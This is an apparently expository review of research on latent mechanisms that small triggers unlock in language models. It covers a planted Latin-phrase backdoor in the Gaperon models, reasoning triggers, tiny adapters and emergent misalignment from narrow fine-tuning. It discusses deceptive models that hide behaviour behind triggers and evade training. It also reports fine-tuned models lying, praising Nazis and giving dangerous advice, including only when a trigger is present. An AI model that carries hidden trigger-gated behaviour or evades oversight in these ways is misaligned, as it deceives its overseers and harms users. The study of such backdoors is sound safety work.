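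Developers could try to find deceptive models by giving them false opportunities to misbehave, then training against any bad behaviour. Hubinger expects this to catch some early examples, but he warns that further training might only make the model more cautious. Waiting for stronger evidence that an opportunity is real would be a smaller change to the model than replacing its goal, so training could make the trigger more demanding and leave the planner intact.

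## A Latin phrase that makes a model switch to French

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe three French-English language models from the French research institute Inria, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights. They planted a harmless backdoor in all three during pretraining so that other researchers would have a safe one to study. The Latin phrase *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* switches each model to French. Kulumba and colleagues studied the 8-billion-weight model.

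The training data included 25,600 passages that start in English and switch to French after the phrase. Another 25,600 switch to German after a different Latin phrase. The middle model trained on four trillion tokens, and each passage appeared once, so the French trigger came up about once every 156 million tokens.

Godey and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 English documents newer than the training data. The trigger phrase for French worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The trigger phrase for German worked nearly as often, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%.

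### How a model normally chooses its language

A model that can write two languages must already have some way of choosing between them, and researchers can control that choice without a trigger phrase. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of five languages and examined their features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity. In the 12-layer models, many early and late features were specific to one language, while the middle layers used much the same features for all five. The researchers could replace one language with another by changing a few frequently active features in the last layers.

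A single steering vector can also switch a model's language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that separates English from Chinese in the activity of a model with two billion weights. Adding it at one layer made 99% of the characters in the model's answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same size. Removing the language signal from the last layer during Chinese prompts reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly reverted to English. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports a similar result in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where changing one feature per language switched the output language in up to 90% of cases.

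### From nine tokens to a French word

The middle Gaperon model has 32 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running list of 4,096 numbers at each position. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position, so information about the trigger has to reach that position to affect the prediction.

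Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger using activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt that contained the phrase and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it again with noise in place of the phrase, and restored the saved activity in one component at a time. They measured each component's contribution by how far restoring its activity moved the output back towards French.

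Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0) gather information about the phrase at the last position. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. The heads seem to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together. Addition doesn't depend on order, which would explain why the phrase usually still works when its words are reordered.

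From then on, the switch depends on that one position. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the position's activity at a single layer with activity from a run without the phrase, which removed nearly all of the effect whichever layer they chose.

The signal is hard to recognise as French in the middle of the network. For each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that tells French from English by the model's internal activity. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. They mostly classified triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, then as French at the last one. Probes usually identify a model's language easily at this depth. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar design.

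The MLP in the last layer then helps turn the signal into French words, accounting for about 63% of the total effect. The attention heads in layer 17 contribute another 22%, but this share varied widely between prompts, and their role is unclear.

The noise was a possible weakness of the experiment, because it produced garbled text instead of English in six of the ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues inspected. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the phrase, and the results for the later layers agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise but 47% with words, so the start of the first stage is less certain.

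### Which attention heads carry the trigger

Three months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French and German in all three model sizes. They looked for the trigger heads by comparing the real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, and for the ordinary language heads by comparing an English context with its translation, without the phrase. In both cases, they ranked the heads by how much each one's activity raised the probability of the right next token in French or German, and kept the top ten.

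They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten that share *x* heads, this is

*x* / (20 − *x*).

Their values ran from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. In the middle model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same language heads also appeared for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted trigger, so planting the triggers can't have created those heads.

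Lasnier and colleagues then disabled the shared heads. The models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, as one would expect if the two cases shared a mechanism. In the two larger models, disabling the heads had no clear effect on predicting French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that training on so much French gave these models other ways to produce the same output.

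### Do the two accounts conflict?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components the model uses for ordinary language, while Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal stays separate from that of ordinary French until the end. Both can be right, because a single component, such as an attention head, can carry several different patterns. In the middle model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the output of the most strongly shared head after the French trigger with its output after ordinary French. The similarity was only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

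The layer locations are also consistent across these results. The three shared heads that stand out most for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where Kulumba and colleagues' probes missed the trigger most completely (17 to 26). One head in layer 17 is prominent for both the French and the German trigger, which is in line with the 22% contribution from that layer's attention.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as "orthogonal", meaning at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists. They calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs gave consistent results only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they found no stable French direction to compare it with. The probes, which are simple classifiers, can still distinguish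 triggered text from ordinary French.

The studies still differ over how much the late attention heads matter. Lasnier and colleagues' ranking puts some of them at the top, but it doesn't measure their share of the whole effect. The last MLP probably matters more for French, since its share is 63% and disabling the shared heads did no harm.

### Suppressing the switch and inducing it

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained many of these on the two smaller Gaperon models and looked for features that mark the trigger. They tried to suppress the switch to French by removing up to ten such features when the phrase was present, and to induce it by adding one feature on ordinary English prompts. Each test used 100 prompts, and a classifier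 identified the language of the model's output.

The contrast between the languages was clearest at layer 15 of the middle model. Removing the features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and the rate of German from 92% to zero. Adding a feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger, but never produced German.

The table gives the best results from several settings at each layer. "Induced" is the share of ordinary prompts on which the model switched language, and "suppressed" is how many percentage points the switching rate fell on prompts with the trigger. Some dictionaries were trained on text with extra examples of the triggers.

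| Model and layer | Dictionary's training text | French induced | French suppressed | German induced | German suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, layer 8 | Ordinary mix | 98% | 5 | 24% | 4 |
| Smallest, layer 12 | Ordinary mix | 28% | 2 | 4% | 86 |
| Middle, layer 15 | Ordinary mix | 95% | 38 | 7% | 2 |
| Middle, layer 15 | Extra triggers | 89% | 79 | 0% | 92 |
| Middle, layer 26 | Ordinary mix | 5% | 6 | 0% | 62 |
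| Middle, layer 26 | Extra triggers | 28% | 6 | 1% | 73 |

Antoun and colleagues conclude that the switch is easier to suppress than to induce. These figures support their conclusion better for German than for French, because French was easier to induce in five of the six rows. A separate test of nearly every layer supports it for both languages. In the smallest model, removing features at layers 2 to 8 lowered the French rate by at least 80 points, while adding a feature at those layers almost never worked. In the middle model, the highest induction rate was 54% for French and 1% for German.

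If the switch involves several steps, suppressing it is easier than starting it, because breaking any one step stops it, while starting it may require several signals at once. The same is true of *eyeless* in the fly.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to training. French made up 24–39% of the models' training text, and German less than 1%. French is a well-developed alternative to English, so a rough push towards it may be enough to make the model switch. German may need a more precise push, or other signals that the phrase supplies.

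But the shortage of German text can't be the whole explanation, because the middle model switches to German for the right phrase 98% of the time. Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without triggers, and one contained a feature that produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts. The best French feature from such a dictionary produced French on 91%. A single direction can therefore be enough for either language, although their other searches failed to find one for German.

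Part of the problem may be that some features respond to a trigger without encoding a language. In the layer-15 dictionary that gave the 89% result, the same feature was the best marker of both the French and the German phrase. If adding that feature signalled only that some trigger was present, a model trained on so much French might well produce French, though this is untested.

A feature can also identify the trigger without controlling the model's response. Some features in the outputs of layer 15's attention heads and MLP identified triggered prompts perfectly, yet adding features from either place produced French at most 2% of the time. The features that could control the switch to French were in the running total that each layer passes to the next. By the last layer, features in the running total had lost this influence, presumably because the signal had already become ordinary French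 output. Removing three of them there left the French rate at 77%, compared with 71% without the removal.

These experiments also show that a key's size depends on where one can intervene. For someone who can change the model's internal activity and has a good dictionary of features, the key to French is one feature out of 32,768, which takes 15 bits to choose. For someone who can only type, the key is a nine-token phrase, which takes about 153 bits to choose with Gaperon's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (the earlier figure of 140 bits assumed a vocabulary of 50,000).

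### What the planted passages taught

The planted passages trained the gate because the model predicted the rest of each passage after the phrase better if it switched to French. In ordinary English text, switching without the phrase made its predictions worse. Training therefore tested the gate both open and closed, whereas the gate in the constructed network never received its trigger and stayed closed.

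The ability to write French came almost entirely from ordinary text. Roughly 1 to 1.6 trillion of the middle model's four trillion training tokens (24–39%) came from French sources, and the 25,600 short passages were negligible by comparison. They only had to connect a new phrase to an ability that ordinary text had already built and kept in use. This resembles the proposal that lost teeth can return only if the animal still builds related ones.

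A stricter test would plant a trigger for a language the model had never read. If the trigger depends on existing ability, the model should produce little of that language beyond what it could learn from the planted passages. The German trigger is not such a test, because the model may have read billions of tokens of German even if German made up only a fraction of 1% of its four trillion training tokens.

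Researchers have also trained models to respond to triggers that control more consequential behaviour than the choice of language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing mechanisms or need their own. The Gaperon experiments also cannot show whether a model would respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training, because the developers trained the model on the exact phrase that makes it switch languages.

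## Step-by-step reasoning switched on by a phrase or a few parameters

The best-known trigger for step-by-step reasoning is the sentence "Let's think step by step", which worked without anyone planting it in the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed it between a question and the model's answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

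A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so answering immediately leaves room for only a short calculation. If it writes out its steps, it can read each result back and use it in the next step. The scores fit this explanation. The sentence made little difference on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and it didn't help small models, which probably made too many mistakes in the individual steps. On MultiArith, accuracy was also far higher with the sentence than with eight solved examples that gave only the answers (33.8%), although it was higher still with eight examples that showed full working (93.0%).

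Some of the other gains came from how the experimenters collected the answers. After the model wrote its reasoning, a second prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence about thinking seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But with a different answer prompt, the model scored 54.3% without that sentence. Changing the answer prompt hardly affected the arithmetic results.

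Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. With the nine that encouraged reasoning, the model's accuracy was between 45.7% and 78.7%, and "First," was one of the best at 77.3%. With the other seven, which were misleading or irrelevant, accuracy was between 9.3% and 18.8%. The reasoning trigger seems to work through its meaning, unlike the Latin phrase, which works like a password. "First," is two tokens long, so its key is at most 31 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The key is probably much shorter, because many other wordings work too.

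Developers now train models to write out their reasoning without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples of these reasoning models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested a reasoning model with half a billion weights. It scored 47.0% on GSM8K, slightly more than PaLM with the added sentence, although PaLM is about a thousand times larger. Its base model, the version before reasoning training, scored 25.0%. A reasoning model with 32 billion weights scored 97.2%, so adding a phrase could improve its score only slightly.

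### How thirteen numbers act on billions of weights

TinyLoRA, the adapter that Morris and colleagues designed, makes a similar change through the weights. Each large table of weights *W* turns one list of numbers into another. The method finds the two input directions that the table amplifies most, and the two output directions that they produce. It then replaces the table with

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

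*V*ᵀ measures how much of the input lies along the two input directions. Each *P* is a fixed two-by-two table of random numbers that mixes these two measurements. Σ scales the result by the weight table's usual strength in those directions, and *U* turns it into a combination of the two output directions. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which set how much of each random mixture to add.

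The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 196 of these tables. Morris and colleagues advise cutting to one number per table before sharing numbers between tables, so each number in a thirteen-number adapter probably serves about 15 tables. Each number scales a fixed change to all of its tables. Together, the thirteen numbers can shift billions of weights, but only in thirteen fixed patterns.

The rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K depends on a questionable baseline. In a second experiment, which used harder training problems, the same untrained model scored 88.2% and a smaller model scored 76.0%. Different prompts or grading might explain the discrepancy. The table shows results from the second experiment, as percentages.

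| Model | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | None | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| 3 billion weights | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| 3 billion weights | All | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 billion weights | None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion weights | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 7 billion weights | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
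| 7 billion weights | All | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Measured against this baseline, training thirteen parameters raised the GSM8K score by less than four points, not 15. It raised the score on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, by ten points. Averaged over the six tests, training thirteen parameters gave the larger model about two thirds of the improvement it got from training all its weights. For the smaller model, training sixteen parameters gave only 29% of the improvement from full training.

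The method worked much less well when the model was trained to imitate worked solutions. Imitation with thirteen parameters raised the score from 76% to 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation makes a tiny adapter waste capacity on phrasing, whereas rewards consistently reinforce the features that lead to correct answers, and the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. The model also hadn't written the worked solutions itself, so imitation might have done better with solutions in its own style.

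Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already have the necessary knowledge and that the adapter mainly changes their style, for example by making them write longer answers. If so, the adapter has much the same effect as the prompt to think step by step. Morris and colleagues tested the models only on mathematics.

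### What the 208 bits leave out

The adapter's 208 bits are enough to reconstruct the change only if you already have the model and the fixed matrices. The random matrices contain no information about mathematics, but *U*, Σ and *V* are useful because they come from the pretrained weights and direct the change along paths the model already uses heavily.

The training run also used far more information than the adapter could store, up to one bit from each of about 90,000 graded attempts. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and kept the best, which adds less than three bits.

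Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a much larger adapter to find a change in the model than to store it. They first train a teacher model with the larger adapter by reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then writes its own answers, and the teacher provides a training signal for every token. They then round the student adapter's numbers to save space. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its adapter compresses to a size about 15,000 times smaller on average. In mathematics, this method gave about 10% more reward than training the small adapter directly for the same number of steps. A good setting for the small adapter can therefore exist even if direct training doesn't find it.

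A change this small can't memorise its training set. Spread over GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, 208 bits is less than 0.03 bits per problem. Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. If a change compresses to *C* bits and training uses *m* problems, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, accuracy on new problems of the same kind falls below training accuracy by at most about

√((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*),

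provided that the researchers sample many answers to each problem. With *C* = 208, *m* = 7,500 and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 10 percentage points. For an ordinary adapter with three million 16-bit numbers, it is far above 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the training problems were new to the pretrained model. If the model had already memorised them, a small adapter might only have to make it recall the answers.

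### How many random changes would work?

The adapter's effective key size could be much smaller than 208 bits if many of its settings work. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured a related quantity by adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model. They define solution density as the share of these random changes that raise a test score by at least a chosen amount, which is the share *p* in the formula for effective key size. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size, so the key for the same improvement gets shorter as models grow.

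The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. In a small experiment with networks that predict curves, Gan and Isola found that the effect of random weight changes depended on how varied the training data was. When a network had been trained on several types of curve, random changes made it produce continuations of many types, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its predictions. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so there was almost no room for improvement.

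Gan and Isola then made 5,000 random variants of a model, scored each on a small set of problems, and let the best 50 vote on the answers to new problems. Picking the top 1% takes less than seven bits of information per variant. The method raised the score of the seven-billion-weight model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by about 20 points on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They found that some of the gains across their tests came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

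In a reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) suggest that the weights need not change at all. They kept the model frozen and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. After the same selection and voting, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for random changes to the weights. Asking the unaltered model 50 times and taking the most common answer scored 77.7%. On Countdown, this vote scored 92.1%, slightly more than either kind of variant.

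Voting explains much of the improvement in these scores, but not the rising density, because Gan and Isola measured density on single variants. A single variant may still score higher only because it is more likely to produce certain words, not because it has any expertise. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights, but show that the gains don't require it. If anything, their result is stronger evidence that the ability was already there, since randomly making some tokens more likely cannot add any mathematical knowledge.

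### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues tested more directly whether a base model already has the mechanisms of a reasoning model. For each reasoning model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features, which sorted the sentences in that model's written reasoning into kinds, such as those that check a result or set a smaller goal. They then trained one steering vector for each kind, to push the base model towards the reasoning model's choice of words.

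In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. If both would choose the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's internal activity determines which steering vector to add to the base model. The share of the gap recovered is

(hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score).

On GSM8K, the largest base model trained by reinforcement learning scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. Recovery averaged 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, over GSM8K and two sets of harder problems. On the harder problems, the two largest models recovered only 49–60%.

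The hybrids recovered far less of the gap for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, but this seems to include a model also trained with reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. The low figure could also mean that their method failed to find the right steering vectors.

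The steering vectors affected only about 5–12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but the trigger was not small, because a complete second model that had already learned to reason decided when to intervene. In tests on two of the pairs, replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. The trained vectors mattered, and so did the reasoning model's timing. These results support the claim that the base models had the mechanisms, but they don't show that a few bits would be enough to organise them.

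An earlier study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), found part of a reasoning mechanism in a base model that could not use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. They fed the distilled model's written reasoning to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base model's internal activity shortly before each change of approach. They used this activity to calculate a steering vector. Adding the vector to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, nor did adding a similar vector taken from the distilled model.

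The base model therefore had a relevant signal but no mechanism to turn it into backtracking. Similarly, *eyeless* has little effect on cells in the fly's wing that receive no suitable signals from their surroundings. This result is compatible with the hybrid experiment because Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, and for that same pair of models the hybrid's recovery ranged from −5.5% to 1.2%. They tested only one pair, and their vector explains only part of the behaviour. The distilled model sometimes backtracked without the signal and sometimes continued as before with it.

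### Does reinforcement learning add ability or uncover it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether a base model could solve the same problems as its trained version if it had enough attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

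1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. At that 1% success rate, the usual formula gives a key of only about seven bits for a correct solution, relative to the model's own random sampling.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The same happened in programming and on problems with images. In one training run, the score for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Training seems to have made the model concentrate on its more reliable approaches and abandon some that occasionally worked.

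A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Coding problems provide a stronger check, because it is very hard to pass a whole set of tests by guessing.

They also found that the base model was fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, though they checked only two problems. A distilled model, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, as one would expect if it had learned new methods from its teacher.

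These results cover particular models and training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change them. It could, because their training made only eight attempts at each problem. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, all eight attempts fail more than 99% of the time. The model then learns nothing from them, because the usual training method works by comparing the attempts with one another. Longer runs and more attempts give the model more chances to find a rare success. Yue and colleagues found that 32 attempts instead of eight improved the results slightly, but the base model still outperformed the trained one in the end.

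Practice on easier problems can also help, because it may make success on harder ones less rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is hard to prove by sampling, because even 1,024 failures by the base model rule out only keys shorter than about eight bits.

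Uncovering an ability can have the same practical effect as adding one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right 25% of the time. It would complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but nobody would have found the complete solution by sampling from it. A forecaster could see this as a sudden new ability, even though training had only made existing skills more reliable.

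### Gains from meaningless rewards

Rewards that contain no information about the task cannot teach a model mathematics, so any improvement they cause must come from something the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition.

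Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they strengthen each behavior as often as they weaken it. One explanation for the gain is clipping, which limits how far a training update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but the limit never stops a token at 90% from rising, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already does most often. For this Qwen model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. According to other work in the review, however, the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal.

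The prompt may also provide information that the reward lacks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models, the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Two versions of OLMo-2 also responded differently to identical attempts and rewards, so the result depends on what the model has already learned.

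A more worrying explanation is that some Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduces a generator of new arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorised. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean test of this kind. Random rewards might therefore have helped a model recall answers instead of working them out, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to "memorization shortcuts".

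Recall would still be a latent mechanism that a small change can trigger, but it would not make the model better at new problems. The same doubt applies to some of the other evidence, because all four of the models trained by reinforcement learning in the hybrid experiment started from Qwen2.5, and TinyLoRA worked best on Qwen models. The doubt is weaker for Yue and colleagues' programming results, because one of their tests used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, many of which were probably too recent for Qwen2.5's pretraining data. It doesn't apply to Kojima and colleagues' results, which came from GPT-3 and PaLM. In their tests, the same sentence also raised the score from 0.2% to 57.6% on a made-up task, joining the last letters of four randomly chosen names.

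## Narrow training that changes a model's behaviour in general

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer is one that is harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

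Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Because the second control used the same code, the effect must depend on what writing insecure code unasked implies about the writer.

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% figure is therefore the fairer estimate. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose from 20% to 65% when the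 prompts resembled coding tasks.

In another variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a chosen trigger was present. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, also only when the trigger was present. Like the Latin phrase, this trigger was planted deliberately, but it switched on a much wider range of behaviour than the training examples contained.

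### How small the change can be

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a rank-one adapter on a single table of weights was enough to cause it. In a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuning could make 40% of answers misaligned while 99% stayed coherent.

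A rank-one adapter is the smallest ordinary LoRA. It consists of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and changes the table's output for an input *x* from *Wx* to

*Wx* + (*a* · *x*) *b*.

The product *a* · *x* is a single number that measures how strongly the input contains one pattern. The adapter multiplies *b* by this number and adds the result to the output. It is in effect a steering vector with its own gate, since *b* sets the direction of the push and *a* determines which inputs receive it. For a table with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the adapter has 10,240 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That is far more than TinyLoRA's 26 bytes, but the adapter can only push the output in one direction, so the variety of the harmful answers must come from the rest of the model.

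In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for this direction in the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity during misaligned answers and subtracted the average during aligned ones. Adding this difference to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and removing it from models trained on different harmful datasets made them behave better. Directions from different datasets were also similar, mostly scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical.

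The direction is less universal than this suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions (average similarity 0.77), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Datasets that look alike seem to share a direction, while insecure code may produce similar behaviour in a different way.

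### A character learned from text

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from text. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. They took the 1,000 features that had become more active and tested each one as a steering vector. Ten of them controlled misalignment most strongly.

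The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

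A model needs features that represent villains and other unpleasant speakers, because it has to predict text from novels, forums and news reports that quote them. Bad advice is more likely when a villain is speaking, so strengthening these features lowers the loss on fine-tuning examples that contain bad advice. It also affects the model's answers about politics, money and human beings.

The same team produced the effect by training on wrong advice about eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no description of a villain, so this is good evidence that the model already had the character. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained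 this way.

Later studies have looked for the source of the character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates those features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

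In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the change needs this existing structure. He had a 14-billion-weight model read the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a cautious one, and used the differences in its activity to find a set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped. When he blocked the directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not separate the general change from the narrow one.

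Nadaf also measured how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in the directions in which fine-tuning had moved them in misaligned models. The curvature of the loss was about seven times as high in those directions as in random ones. If these weights belonged to a dormant mechanism, moving them should barely affect the loss. The result fits a shared mechanism better, although it comes from one model.

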